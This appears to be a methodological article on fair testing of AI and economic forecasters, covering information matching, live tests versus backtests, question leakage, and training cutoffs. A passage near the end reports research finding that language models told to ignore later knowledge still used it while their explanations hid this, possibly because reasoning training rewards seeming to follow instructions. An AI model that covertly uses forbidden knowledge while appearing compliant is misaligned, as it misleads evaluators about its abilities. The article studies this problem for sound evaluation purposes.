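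The match was imperfect at lead times of four days or more because ECMWF runs HRES for only 3.75 days from 06 and 18 UTC. For those lead times, Lam and colleagues had to use HRES forecasts from 00 and 12 UTC, which tend to have slightly smaller errors. The difference shrinks with lead time and seemed to be settling at less than 2%, so they judged that it would favor HRES a little without changing their conclusions. GraphCast had a smaller error than HRES on 90.3% of 1,380 combinations of variable, altitude and lead time.

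To compare GraphCast with Pangu-Weather, an AI model from Huawei, Lam and colleagues went back to start times of 00 and 12 UTC, which the published Pangu-Weather results used. Both models had nine hours of look-ahead, and GraphCast had the smaller error on 99.2% of 252 measures. Lam and colleagues left HRES out of this comparison because it would have been at a disadvantage. A start time that is fair for one pair of models can be unfair for another, and ranking all three models on one leaderboard would have required a new set of forecasts.

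Bonavita (2023), of ECMWF, argued in *On some limitations of current data-driven weather forecasting models* that a fair comparison requires forecasts that start from the same observations. He estimated that starting from ERA5 adds about six hours of skill, which would make a forecast five days ahead roughly as good as a competitor's forecast four and three-quarter days ahead. To illustrate, he compared two sets of forecasts from ECMWF's physics-based model, one starting from six-hour windows of observations and the other from 12-hour windows. The forecasts from the 12-hour windows scored visibly better.

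Bonavita then removed the advantage in a different way, by starting Pangu-Weather from ECMWF's operational estimates, which the physics-based model also uses. The two models had broadly similar errors for the first three days, and Pangu-Weather was marginally better from day three to day ten. But Pangu-Weather had been trained on ERA5, and he acknowledged that unfamiliar starting data might put it at a slight disadvantage. In *Validating Deep-Learning Weather Forecast Models on Recent High-Impact Extreme Events*, Pasche, Wider and colleagues (2024) instead started the AI models from ERA5, as is conventional in machine learning, though they note that ERA5 is not available when an operational forecast has to go out. Their method shows how the models perform under the conditions they were trained in, while Bonavita's is closer to a test of what a weather service could use.

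Researchers disagree about how long the benefit of extra look-ahead lasts. Lam and colleagues found that it visibly improved GraphCast's forecasts and that the improvement persisted at long lead times. Pasche and colleagues, citing the same experiment, call the effect small, particularly at long lead times. They matched the start times for one comparison of average errors, but they used all four daily start times in the rest of their analysis.

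Suppose, for simplicity, that a forecast's error grows in proportion to its lead time. A six-hour head start then reduces the error by 25% one day ahead, but by only 2.5% ten days ahead. Whether 2.5% can be ignored depends on how close the competitors are. GraphCast's error for the height of the 500 hPa surface was about 7–14% smaller than that of HRES, which is too large a lead for a 2.5% effect to explain. If two AI models differ by only 2%, however, an effect of that size could decide the ranking.

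### Federal Reserve forecasts and a common starting point

Federal Reserve staff prepared a forecast of the US economy before each meeting of the bank's interest-rate committee, in a document called the Greenbook. The Federal Reserve releases these forecasts only after five years. Economists have long compared them with private forecasts to find out whether the central bank knows something that others don't. But private forecasters work to different deadlines. If a new inflation figure comes out after a private survey but before the Greenbook, the staff may look more skillful simply because they forecast later.

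Some researchers have tested whether the advantage came from more recent data by looking at how it changes with lead time, since recent data should help most with the near future. *Revisiting the Greenbook's relative forecasting performance* reports that the Greenbook was better than private forecasters on inflation but not on growth. Its advantage on inflation was larger at longer lead times and held up when the analysis allowed for a timing disadvantage, which suggests that it did not come from recent data. D'Agostino and Whelan, in *Federal Reserve Information*, found that after 1991 the staff's advantage one year ahead steadily eroded, and evidence of superiority remained only for the very near term. This is consistent with the staff having more recent information, but they could also have been better at interpreting the same recent data.

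Faust and Wright (2007), in *Comparing Greenbook and Reduced Form Forecasts using a Large Realtime Dataset*, compared the Federal Reserve's Greenbook forecasts with those from statistical models because a model can forecast from any date the researcher chooses. The Federal Reserve had saved its economic database on the day it issued each Greenbook. Faust and Wright took 145 snapshots from these files, dated March 1980 to December 2000, and had each model forecast from the figures as they stood on that day. When they repeated the exercise with revised figures from the end of 2000, as both the models' data and the outcomes, every method's errors were smaller, although the ranking of methods was similar.

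Even with the same data, the staff had one advantage, which was the great effort they put into estimating the current state of the economy. For example, they copied parts of the official statisticians' procedure to work out a growth figure before it was published, and they adjusted for strikes and hurricanes. Faust and Wright therefore gave the models the Greenbook's estimate for the current quarter, as if it were data, and had them forecast from there. They then repeated this with later starting points, until the models also had the Greenbook's forecasts for the next three quarters.

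The table shows their results for the simplest competitor, an autoregression that predicts a series from its own last four quarters. The figures are root mean squared errors in percentage points at an annual rate. Inflation is the change in the GDP deflator, a broad price index.

| Forecast | Greenbook | Autoregression, from last quarter | From Greenbook's current quarter | From Greenbook's third quarter ahead |
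|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth, current quarter | 2.17 | 2.77 | – | – |
| Growth, one quarter ahead | 2.75 | 2.75 | 2.66 | – |
| Growth, four quarters ahead | 2.57 | 2.69 | 2.66 | 2.55 |
| Inflation, four quarters ahead | 1.06 | 1.45 | 1.41 | 1.23 |

For growth, the staff's forecasts were clearly more accurate only for the current quarter. Beyond that, a model using only past growth did about as well. For inflation, the autoregression was still less accurate than the Greenbook even after receiving the Greenbook's forecasts for three quarters. Given the same forecasts, the model that was generally best on inflation, a weighted average of many small models, nearly matched the Greenbook with an error of 1.08, and another model slightly beat it with an error of 1.05. But both were forecasting only one quarter beyond the Greenbook forecasts they had received.

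Giving forecasters a common starting point therefore shows where one has an advantage, but not always why. Faust and Wright left open whether the Greenbook's remaining lead on inflation came from more information or better use of it. They also left a comparison with private forecasters for later work because of the difference in timing. Even with equal information, forecasters may not be answering the same question, since the staff based the Greenbook forecasts on a path for interest rates that they did not necessarily expect.

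Even when two forecasters have exactly the same information, there may be little forecasting skill to compare. A Federal Reserve Board analysis covering 1992–2004 found that a model based on economic theory, re-estimated at each Greenbook date, was often more accurate than the Greenbook. But all the forecasts it compared had almost no ability to predict changes in growth and inflation from one quarter ahead, so ranking first among them was no reason to rely on the model.

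### Three aims and the matching each requires

A tester of AI systems has to decide which differences in information are unfair and which are part of the skill being tested. The answer depends on the claim the ranking is meant to support.

**Reasoning on identical evidence.** A developer choosing between two language models wants to know which one draws better conclusions from the same documents. The tester gives both models the same question, forecast date and documents, and turns off their search tools. Only this one of the three designs can separate reasoning from research. It is also easy to repeat, because the documents can come from a frozen archive.

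If the systems normally do their own research, the tester can save what each one found and swap it, much as Faust and Wright gave the Greenbook's estimates to their models. Suppose the Brier scores are as follows (the numbers are invented):

| | With A's documents | With B's documents |
|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| System B | 0.16 | 0.18 |

When each forecaster uses its own documents, A scores 0.15 and B scores 0.18, so A leads by 0.03. A leads by 0.01 when both use A's documents and trails by 0.01 when both use B's. Averaged over the two sets of documents, they reason equally well, so A's lead comes from finding better documents.

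Giving models the same documents can show which one reasons better from those documents, but not which one forecasts better in practice, where each might have found different documents. The choice of documents can also favor one system, and a model may do worse with material unlike what it usually works with, as Bonavita feared for Pangu-Weather. Models given identical documents may still have different information, because their training data may end at different dates.

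To compare whole forecasting systems, including their research, a tester fixes the question and the forecast date and lets each system find and use anything public at that moment. This suits people who buy forecasts, since they don't care whether an accurate probability came from good research or good reasoning. Research is also a large part of forecasting skill. The Federal Reserve's staff, for example, did best at estimating the current quarter, and much of that came from careful work on incoming data. A test that gave every forecaster the staff's estimate would hide this skill.

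This is fair in a precise sense. Let p be the ideal forecast from everything public on the forecast date. A system that uses only public information and reports r has an expected Brier score of

E[p(1 − p)] + E(p − r)².

The first term is the same for every system, so any difference in expected score comes from how close each system got to p. A system that missed or misread an important document still had the chance to do better. The comparison fails if one system answers a week later, because p and the first term are then different for that system. It also fails if one system has private data or a subscription that the others lack.

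The ranking can show which system, with its search tools and budget, gave the most accurate forecasts on those dates. It isn't a reliable measure of the underlying language model, because a weaker model with an excellent search tool may come first, and the order may change if the models use a different search tool.

Many questions already have a public forecast, such as a market price or a survey average. A decision-maker who can read that forecast for free gains from an AI system only if the system improves on it. The tester therefore records both forecasts at the same time and measures how much better the two combined perform than the public forecast alone.

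Let m be the public forecast and s the system's. Combining them gives m + w(s − m), where w is the weight on the system. The weight that minimizes the expected Brier score is

w = E[(y − m)(s − m)] ÷ E(s − m)².

The best weight on the system in a weighted average with the public forecast is positive if, when the two disagree, the outcome lies on average on the system's side of the public forecast. A system can therefore improve the combined forecast even if it is less accurate than the public forecast. Suppose the public forecast uses a signal that moves an even-odds question to 0.8 or 0.2, the system uses a separate signal that moves it to 0.7 or 0.3, and the two signals err independently. The public forecast's Brier score is 0.16 and the system's is 0.21. The best weight on the system is about a quarter, and the combined forecast scores 0.154. Someone who knew how reliable both signals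 were could combine them better and score 0.143.

Faust and Wright tried weighted averages of the Greenbook and the model that had generally done best on inflation. For inflation, the best average put nearly all the weight on the Greenbook. For growth beyond the current quarter, an equal split was about best but reduced the error only modestly. They chose the best weights using the same forecasts they scored, which makes any combination look a little better than it would have in use. A tester of AI systems should set the weight on earlier questions and keep it fixed for the questions being scored.

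The tester also has to say whether the systems could see the public forecast. If they could, their information sets contain it, so by the result for nested sets an ideal system would score at least as well as the public forecast, and a system that scores worse has made poor use of what it read. If they couldn't, a low score alone is no evidence against them, and it is fairer to test the combination of each system's forecast with the public one. In either case, the ranking shows only which system added the most to that particular public forecast at that time. For example, a system that copies an accurate market price adds nothing to it, even though its Brier score will be excellent.

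## Choosing a live test or a backtest, the questions and the forecast dates

A tester first chooses between a live test and a backtest, which uses questions that have already resolved. In a live test, no system can look up the outcomes, but the tester has to wait for them. A backtest gives scores immediately, but the outcomes are on record, so a system may find them or work them out.

A live test takes at least as long as the lead time of its forecasts. When that is five months, developers may have replaced the models by the time the test ends. Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, cut the wait to two or three days with their own live test, Polymarket-Sim. Each day they take 30 questions from Polymarket that are due to resolve the next day, so the test only measures forecasts about a day ahead.

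Backtests are much faster than live tests. FutureSearch, which develops forecasting agents, can score a change to its system on 1,907 past questions within hours, at a cost of about $2,000, while it says live testing yields only a few noisy results a year. In a backtest, each version of the system also gets the same questions and the same frozen archive of the web, which makes it easier to trace a difference in score to the change. As *WORLDREASONER* (Chi, Chamoun and colleagues, 2026) points out, nobody can repeat a live test exactly, because the information online changes between runs. But *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) emphasizes that an agent in a frozen archive has no live web access and fewer tools than it would have in use.

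Backtests also limit lead time. The forecast date should come after the model's knowledge cutoff, and the question must have closed by the day of the test, so the longest possible lead time is the gap between the cutoff and the test. If a model's cutoff was six months ago, a backtest can't measure its forecasts a year ahead. Paleka and colleagues found that this gap is shrinking, because developers now release models sooner after their cutoffs and replace them faster. Neither design can therefore provide much evidence about a new model's long-range forecasts soon after its release. For shorter lead times, a developer can use backtests to improve a system and a live test to check the final version.

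### FutureX, a live test in weekly rounds

FutureX is a live benchmark for AI agents, most of which can search the web. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2026) used it to compare 25 models and agents. The first version of their paper, *FutureX* (2025), describes the procedure. Software collects questions from 195 websites, which the researchers selected from 2,008 candidates. Each question has a start date several days before its resolution date. On the start date, the software runs the agents and stores their predictions. After the resolution date, it searches the web for the outcome and scores the predictions. The 2025 version calls live testing "probably the only methodologically sound way" to evaluate forecasting, because past questions can give away their outcomes and searches about past events return results shaped by hindsight.

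FutureX now runs in weekly rounds. According to *Harnessing Pre-Resolution Signals for Future Prediction Agents* (2026), developers submit predictions on Wednesdays, and Chai and colleagues received their results about two weeks later. FutureX asks for answers rather than probabilities, so its scores don't penalize overconfidence. The hardest of its four levels, which includes questions such as what a company's exact revenue will be, counts for 40% of the overall score.

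*Futurex Online*, the question set for one week in August 2026, has questions due to resolve between 08:05 on Wednesday 19 August and the end of Tuesday 25 August, China time. Lead times within a round therefore range from hours to almost a week. This is fair to systems that submit at the same moment, since they all face the same mix, but a few hours' difference in submission time can matter. For example, the UK's July inflation figure was due at about 14:00 on the Wednesday, so an agent that searched the web at 15:00 could have read the answer.

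Agents that submit late can therefore search for published answers to some of the questions in a live test. ForecastBench gives developers a 24-hour window every two weeks to submit forecasts. Chai and colleagues submitted two sets of forecasts to the organizers, ran other agents themselves, and later scored those agents' forecasts against the published outcomes. They excluded three agents that finished after the deadline because those agents could have found outcomes by searching. A late forecast is still valid if the question is open, but it should be grouped with others made on the same date. Organizers can check the timing of forecasts by running the agents themselves, as FutureX originally did, or by recording when each forecast arrives.

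Scores from different rounds are not comparable either. Chai and colleagues entered nine systems in three consecutive weekly FutureX rounds. All nine scored lower in the second week than in the first, by 10 to 23 points out of 100, and a different system led each week. If a developer had tested an old system in the first week and an improved one in the second, the improved system could easily have scored lower.

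A published FutureX score may come from a backtest rather than a live test. *ForeDreamer* (2026) reports results on 208 FutureX questions that had already resolved, with end times from January to March 2026. *Distilling Temporal Search and Reasoning* (2026) also uses past FutureX questions, to avoid waiting for new ones to resolve. Both sets of results need the same leakage checks as any other backtest.

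### Questions that give away their answers

Paleka and colleagues imagine a 2025 backtest that includes a reasonable question from 2021, whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the question could have resolved by 2025 only if the answer was "no". A system that knows it is taking the test in 2025 can work this out without any information about her health. Paleka and colleagues call this logical leakage. Search filters and training cutoffs don't prevent it, because the clue is that the question is in the test.

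Distant deadlines can also give away the answers in a backtest. Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, tested a system built on GPT-4 with questions that had resolved between June 2023 and January 2024. One question was whether Sudan would experience a civil war before 2036. Because that deadline was still years away, the question could only have resolved by January 2024 if the answer was "yes". Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in the dataset had resolved early in this way and so required no forecasting. In PROPHET, a dataset of questions that had resolved by August 2024, the share was at least 10%.

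A leak of 3.8% is too small to change Halawi and colleagues' main result. Their system had a Brier score of 0.179, compared with 0.149 for the combined forecasts of people on the platforms that supplied the questions. If the system got 3.8% of its questions exactly right, and those questions were of typical difficulty for it, its score would improve by only about 0.007. An improvement of that size could still reverse the order of two closely matched AI systems if only one of them benefited. Paleka and colleagues have no proof that any system exploited the leak, but a system could benefit without deliberate reasoning. If questions with distant deadlines enter the test only when the event has happened, a system that habitually overestimates the chance of dramatic events will do well on them.

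Under Paleka and colleagues' rule, a backtest can include a question only if the tester could verify every possible answer by the time of the test. If the question has a deadline, the deadline must have passed. The tester should select questions by their scheduled close and keep all of them, whether they resolved early or on time. The Sudan question will not be eligible until 2036. The question about the Queen became eligible on what would have been her hundredth birthday, although current models' training data will include her death in 2022.

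A live test can have a similar problem if the tester publishes results before all the questions have closed. Suppose the tester scores whatever has resolved after two weeks. A question on whether a minister will resign by December then counts only if the minister has already resigned, so answering 100% gets the best score. Questions about a fixed date avoid this problem because they can't resolve early either way. For example, ForecastBench asked whether the temperature at Orly, near Paris, would be higher on 6 September 2026 than on 30 August.

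Testers who need more questions can have a language model write them from later news reports, but this introduces another bias because news reports mostly cover things that happened. Daily Oracle, a benchmark that Dai, Teehan and Ren generated from daily news, includes a question on whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would have asked this beforehand, and the detail suggests that the answer is "yes". Paleka and colleagues estimate that over 90% of the dataset's questions are overly specific in this way, though they acknowledge that this judgement is subjective.

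One test measured how much the wording of questions gives away by training a small language model from 2021 to answer them without any documents. The model had no knowledge of the events, but it was right on more than 80% of Daily Oracle's yes-or-no questions, where always giving the same answer would have scored 50%. On questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold, the same method scored only 55% and 59%. Any tester can run this check with little compute before a backtest.

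One partial remedy is to add versions of the questions that are altered slightly to reverse the answer. This balances the answers, but the questions can still be ones that nobody would have thought to ask beforehand. It also doesn't add questions that the news never prompted. If a company closes in early 2025, few later articles will mention it, so a question about its third-quarter revenue (zero) is unlikely to appear, though it would have been sensible to ask in 2024.

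### Counting lead time to the scheduled close

On 17 April 2023, a question opened on whether SpaceX's Starship rocket would lift off before 1 May. It lifted off on 20 April, and the question resolved "yes" ten days early. A forecast made on the opening day came 13 days before the scheduled close but only three days before the resolution. The tester should record the lead time as 13 days, since nobody knew on 17 April that the question would end early.

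Suppose 100 questions open on the same day, each asking whether a certain event will happen within 100 days. For 30 questions the event happens, at a steady rate of three every ten days, and the other 70 resolve "no" on day 100. A forecaster gives every question a 30% probability of "yes" on the opening day.

| Group | Questions | Resolved "yes" | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolved within 50 days | 15 | 15 | 0.49 |
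| Resolved after 50 days | 85 | 15 | 0.16 |
| All questions, by scheduled close | 100 | 30 | 0.21 |

The forecaster made all 100 forecasts on the same day, with the same lead time. Only a "yes" can end one of these questions early, so grouping the forecasts by actual time to resolution makes those closest to the event look three times as bad as the others. A system that forecast 90% every time would score 0.01 in the group that resolved early and appear excellent at short lead times.

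Choosing the forecast date by counting back from the actual resolution is even worse. Suppose the tester asks each question seven days before it resolved. The 70 "no" questions then all have a forecast date of day 93. Any question with an earlier forecast date must have resolved "yes", and a system that can see both the date and the deadline can answer it with certainty. Halawi and colleagues warned against this in 2024. They calculated their forecast dates from the scheduled close and dropped any that fell after the question had resolved. Their questions were open for about 70 days on average but resolved after about 42, and they kept 86% of the dates.

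Even with those dates dropped, scores can improve over time without any added forecasting skill, and a tester should allow for this. In the invented case, 85 questions are still open on day 50, and 15 of them will resolve "yes". On day 90, 73 are open and only three will resolve "yes". A forecaster who knows only these frequencies scores 0.21 on the opening day, 0.15 on day 50 and 0.04 on day 90, just by noticing that the event hasn't happened yet. A base rate that the tester recalculates on each date for the questions still open improves just as much, so it makes a suitable reference forecast.

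### Setting the forecast dates

The simplest schedule uses one forecast date for every question, as FutureX and ForecastBench do in each round. All the systems then have access to the same public information, but lead times differ between questions. On ForecastBench, they run from one week to ten years for questions that the organizers generate from statistical data. The tester has to separate the different lead times before reporting a score.

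Halawi and colleagues instead used five forecast dates for each question. If a question was open for D days, forecast number k took place

(D − 1)^(k/5) days after opening.

For a question open for 70 days, this gives days 2, 5, 13, 30 and 69. The dates are close together at the start because questions are often most active soon after they open, and because some are scheduled to close long after they are likely to resolve. On the questions used to develop the system, it outperformed the human crowd on the first three dates and fell behind on the last two. On the final test questions, the crowd was ahead even on the first three dates, with a Brier score of 0.162 to the system's 0.186. These results are from early 2024 and are weak evidence about current models, but the schedule is still useful. Its main weakness is that five forecasts on one question share an outcome, so they provide much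 less evidence than forecasts on five separate questions. For this reason, Halawi and colleagues acknowledge that their standard errors are probably too small.

Other testers place forecasts at fixed fractions of a question's life. *LEAF* (Tan, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) lists a forecast frequency of 10% for its Polymarket questions, which apparently means one forecast for each tenth of a question's life. TimeSeek similarly spread its five checkpoints between each market's opening and close. Every question, however short, then contributes to every group, and the tester can see how a system updates its forecasts over time. But the same fraction gives a longer lead time for a long question than for a short one.

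| Forecast date | Lead time if open 2 days | If open 70 days | If open 300 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway through the question's life | 1 day | 35 days | 150 days |
| Fourth of Halawi and colleagues' five dates | 1 day | 40 days | 204 days |
| Seven days before the scheduled close | – | 7 days | 7 days |

A score from halfway through a question's life can describe a forecast made one day or five months ahead. Two systems that answered the same questions on the same dates are still comparable. But a reader can't compare them with a system scored at the halfway point of different questions, or tell from the average score how well either of the two forecasts a month ahead.

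Chi and colleagues set forecast dates at fractions of a question's life to measure how accuracy changes over time. Their benchmark, WorldReasoner, has 345 resolved questions and an archive of dated articles. They ran three models as agents that could search only articles from before the forecast date. Accuracy rose from about 62–65% when the forecast date was in the first third of a question's life to about 77–80% on the day before resolution. When the agents could search the live web after the events, accuracy was about 86–94%, so they gave some wrong answers even when they could look up the outcome.

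Part of the rise from the first third to the last day may come from the choice of dates. Chi and colleagues measured each question's life up to its resolution date. If a question resolved well before its deadline, an agent that saw the forecast date had a clue that the answer was "yes", and the clue was strongest on the day before resolution. The size of this effect depends on how many of the questions could resolve early. The figures are also for accuracy rather than the Brier score. The main comparisons used 120 of the questions, so each percentage has a standard error of about four points.

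The best way to measure how well a system forecasts at a particular lead time is to collect forecasts a fixed number of days before each question's scheduled close, such as 90, 30, seven and one. Each group of forecasts then has the same lead time, which makes its results clear and easier to compare across benchmarks. However, short questions have no forecasts at the longer lead times, and questions reach a given lead time on different calendar dates, so a live test has to run almost every day.

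Filtering questions can also change the mix of lead times. Many testers remove questions that attracted few forecasters, assuming that nobody cares about them. Over half of Manifold's questions in the second half of 2024 had fewer than 12 forecasters. Paleka and colleagues found that such a filter also removes many reasonable questions, especially those that resolve too quickly to attract a crowd. A tester should therefore count the questions at each lead time after filtering.

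### One forecast date and a few shared events

When a test uses a single forecast date, many outcomes depend on the same few events, so a large number of questions can provide less evidence than it seems to. In September 2024, for example, forecasts of US policy for 2025 depended on who would win the presidential election. A good forecaster would have estimated the probability of each policy under either winner and averaged the two. But a forecaster who simply assumed that one candidate would win had a good chance of scoring better on hundreds of questions at once.

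Paleka and colleagues illustrate this with coins. A hidden fair coin determines whether all the coins in a test land heads two-thirds of the time or one-third of the time. An honest forecaster gives each toss a 50% chance of heads and has a Brier score of 0.25. A gambler always gives heads a two-thirds chance and has an expected score of 0.22 if the hidden coin favors heads and 0.33 if it favors tails, for an average of 0.28. The gambler is the worse forecaster but, given enough tosses, wins half of all such tests. Adding more tosses doesn't fix this, because they all depend on the same hidden coin.

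Adding more forecast dates does help. Suppose the tester repeats the test on ten dates, each with its own hidden coin and many tosses. To beat the honest forecaster, the gambler must now guess at least eight of the ten coins correctly, which has a probability of about 5%.

A system can get the same advantage without trying to gamble. If many models with different biases enter a benchmark, the winner may be the one whose bias happened to match the event that most affected the scores. Paleka and colleagues say it is unclear whether current models make consistent bets of this kind, since their answers to related questions often contradict each other. Still, the winner's score is likely to overstate its skill.

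Questions can also be related in more ordinary ways, such as sharing a topic or a data source. The August 2026 FutureX round had two questions on the same Federal Reserve minutes and two each on the quarterly results of Analog Devices and the software company BILL. In the version of ForecastBench that Paleka and colleagues examined, half of the 6,402 questions came from one database of armed conflicts and followed two templates.

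The tester has to vary the forecast dates as well as the resolution dates. Forecasts made in September 2024 about February, May and August 2025, for example, all depended on the same election. The forecast dates should be far enough apart that the main uncertainties of one period are settled before the next begins. A live benchmark spreads out its forecast dates gradually as it adds rounds, while a backtest can cover several periods at once if the model's cutoff is early enough. Some events, such as the COVID-19 pandemic, affect almost every question for a long time, so the tester should group related questions when calculating the margin of error.

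## Keeping known outcomes out of the model's training data

Testers usually try to keep known outcomes out of a backtest by choosing questions that resolved after the model's stated knowledge cutoff. But Paleka and colleagues point out that developers publish that date to tell users when answers may become unreliable, not to guarantee that the model has seen nothing later.

### Why a stated cutoff is not a guarantee

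A stated cutoff may cover only the first stage of training, in which the model learns from general text. Developers then fine-tune the model, partly on people's ratings of its answers, and this newer material can mention events after the cutoff. The system prompt, the instructions a developer puts before every conversation, can also contain later information. The system prompt for Anthropic's Claude app reportedly included Donald Trump's inauguration on 20 January 2025, although the model's cutoff was November 2024.

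Paleka and colleagues tested the August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o for information from after its stated cutoff of October 2023. They asked when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023, and the response was that there was no public record of a meeting. After they added a system prompt giving the cutoff as November 2023, the model produced the correct date and place, 15 November in San Francisco. The meeting was announced on 8 November. However, they caution that this doesn't prove a leak, because in October the press was already discussing a visit, and the date could have been a guess.

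Researchers can estimate where a model's knowledge ends by asking it about dated facts and finding where its accuracy drops. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did this with 2,226 multiple-choice questions on US economic data, share prices and interest-rate decisions. Llama-3.3-70B fell to chance on facts from after mid-2021, though its stated cutoff is December 2023. For a backtest, it is more dangerous when a model's knowledge extends past its stated cutoff, because the model may already have seen the outcomes it is asked to predict. DeepSeek's summary of the training data for V4-Flash points to a cutoff of about May 2025, but an outside audit put the effective cutoff at July, according to *Re-Search* (2026).

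*HindsightBench* (2026) measured the cutoffs of twelve models, which ranged from December 2023 to October 2025. Five fell inside the period that a tester might have assumed was safe for every model, so the tester needs to check each model separately. *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) fits a curve to monthly accuracy and reports the month when accuracy starts to fall and the month when it stops falling. The second month is the safer starting point for a backtest. But even a model that does badly on a month's share prices may have learned who won an election that month, so a measured cutoff earlier than the stated one is no reason to start the backtest sooner.

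Asking the model to report its own knowledge doesn't work either. In Qian and colleagues' test, GPT-5 answered 76% of the main set of questions correctly but labeled only 38% of the answers as known. It got 61% of the questions it labeled unknown right, where guessing would have scored about 27%.

### Waiting a few months or until the release date

Testers can leave a buffer of a few months after the model's stated training cutoff, which Paleka and colleagues consider prudent and think may be enough in practice. The release date is a stricter bound because training ends before release, so the model can't have learned from later events. This holds only if the developer doesn't change the model after release, but most developers give each new version its own name. Testers still have to check for later changes to the system prompt.

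The number of questions lost to either remedy depends on the lead time. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a cutoff of July 2025 and a release in late September. Suppose a tester runs a backtest at the end of December 2025 and can find 200 suitable questions for each month of forecast dates. Each question's forecast date and close must both fall between the chosen starting point and the day of the test.

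| Starting point | Months available | Questions one week ahead | Questions two months ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated cutoff (end of July) | 5 | 950 | 600 |
| One-month buffer (end of August) | 4 | 750 | 400 |
| Release date (end of September) | 3 | 550 | 200 |

Starting from the release date instead of the stated cutoff removes 42% of the one-week questions, two-thirds of the two-month ones and all of the three-month ones. A three-month buffer after the cutoff would make no sense for this model, since it would end after the release date. For Claude Opus 4.1, which has a listed cutoff of March 2025 and came out in August, the buffer would keep more than a month of questions that starting from the release date would exclude. A developer comparing versions of a system can reasonably use the buffer, but a published claim about forecasting skill should rest on questions from after the release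 date where there are enough of them.

### Telling the model to ignore what it knows

There are far more questions from before a model's training cutoff than after it, so testers have tried to use the earlier ones by telling the model to answer as if it were an earlier date. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this method on nine models with about 470 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus tournaments. About 200 of the questions resolved before the earliest of the models' cutoffs, April 2024, so any of the models could have seen the answers. The rest resolved after the latest cutoff, January 2025. The models were told to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023. If the instruction worked and the two groups of questions were equally hard, the models should have scored about the same on both.

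The models did much better on the older questions. The instruction closed only 48% of the gap in Brier scores between the older and newer questions. It closed 91% of the gap for business questions but 33% for politics and geopolitics, perhaps because heavy news coverage makes outcomes harder to suppress.

The models' explanations gave little sign of leakage. When Li and colleagues asked for step-by-step reasoning under the same instruction, scores changed little, and an automated check found no reference to later events in more than 98% of the explanations. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 4% chance of a lasting ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine by January 2024, reasoning that such ceasefires are rare. A good forecaster who didn't know the outcome could have written the same thing, so a tester can't detect leakage by reading one answer. The evidence comes from the pattern of scores over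 many questions.

The gap that remained was larger for the three models trained specifically to reason (0.086) than for the other six (0.064). With step-by-step reasoning, the gaps were 0.097 and 0.067. Li and colleagues suggest that this training rewards models for reaching the right answer while appearing to follow instructions. The comparison can't confirm this explanation, because the three models may have memorized more.

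Li and colleagues also checked whether the older questions were easier. The Metaculus community's forecasts from each question's first two weeks had Brier scores of 0.232 on the older group and 0.243 on the newer one, so people found the two groups about equally hard. But people forecast with current news. A model that fully followed the instruction would have been forecasting at most 16 months ahead for the older questions and at least two years ahead for the newer ones, so some gap might still have remained.

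### What one pair of models can show

Li and colleagues' main control compares two models on the same questions, so that differences between questions don't affect the result. On questions from the last quarter of 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2 had a Brier score of 0.136 and GPT-5.1 had 0.204. GPT-5.1's cutoff was September 2024, so its training data shouldn't have included the outcomes, whereas DeepSeek's training data ran to around the end of the year. On questions whose outcomes couldn't have been in either model's training data, DeepSeek did slightly worse, at 0.23 to GPT-5.1's 0.21. General ability is therefore unlikely to explain DeepSeek's lead of 0.068 in late 2024.

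This is good evidence that question difficulty doesn't explain everything, but it comes from only one pair of models in one quarter. The published comparison omits the number of questions and the margin of error. If the difference between the models' scores has a standard deviation of 0.15 across questions, 50 questions would give a standard error of 0.021, and chance would be a very unlikely explanation for the lead. With ten questions, the standard error would be 0.047 and the lead could easily be luck. DeepSeek may also have been better on that quarter's topics.

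DeepSeek's cutoff is uncertain too. Li and colleagues give it as December 2024 in one place and January 2025 in another, Qian and colleagues found no published date, and *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* lists October 2025. The scores fit the earlier dates better, since DeepSeek's Brier score rose by about 0.17 after January 2025. GPT-5.1's rose by about 0.13 after September 2024. Leakage would make each model's score worsen after its own cutoff, as happened here, but the evidence still comes from the same two models. Repeating the comparison for every pair of the nine models with different cutoffs would show how large the effect usually is.

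Qian and colleagues tested this independently by giving the same model the same facts with and without a date instruction. When they told GPT-5 to answer as of a past date, the share of answers it claimed to already know fell from 39% to 1%, but its accuracy hardly changed. An instruction can therefore change what a model reports about its knowledge with little effect on its accuracy. The questions were multiple-choice and about economic data, so the results don't show how much a Brier score for probability forecasts would improve.

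Researchers with access to a model's internal workings can try to adjust them directly. *Forecasting With LLMs* (2026) reports that amplifying features related to awareness of time made models rely less on knowledge of later events. But reducing this reliance isn't enough to make a backtest on known outcomes safe, and most testers don't have this kind of access to commercial models.

### Fake dates and dated reasons

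Eliseev and Seleznev (2026), in *Fake Date Tests*, developed a way to check whether a model follows an instruction to ignore what it knows from after a cutoff date. For example, they gave a model US interest-rate, inflation and growth figures from May 2005 and asked it to forecast one year ahead without using any other knowledge from after May 2002. They then repeated the request but told the model that the date was 15 February 2030. A model that followed the instruction should make the same range of forecasts in both cases.

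They did this for 80 dates between 2005 and 2025, with 100 forecasts for each real date and 100 for the fake one, and tested whether the two distributions differed by more than chance. The distributions did differ for all three models tested (Kimi-K2, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1) and all three economic variables, with especially large differences around the 2008 financial crisis and the 2020 pandemic. The models usually concluded that a recession was beginning when given the November 2008 figures with the real date, but their forecasts were higher when the same figures came with the fake date.

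Failing the test doesn't mean that a model used the outcome. The instruction excluded the three years before the forecast date, and the explanations that Eliseev and Seleznev read mostly drew on events from those years, which a real forecaster in 2008 would have known about. When they moved the cutoff up to the forecast date in a second version, the models failed again. The models could have learned the outcome in training, or they could have had detailed background on 2008 that they will lack for dates after their release. Either would make past accuracy a poor guide to future accuracy.

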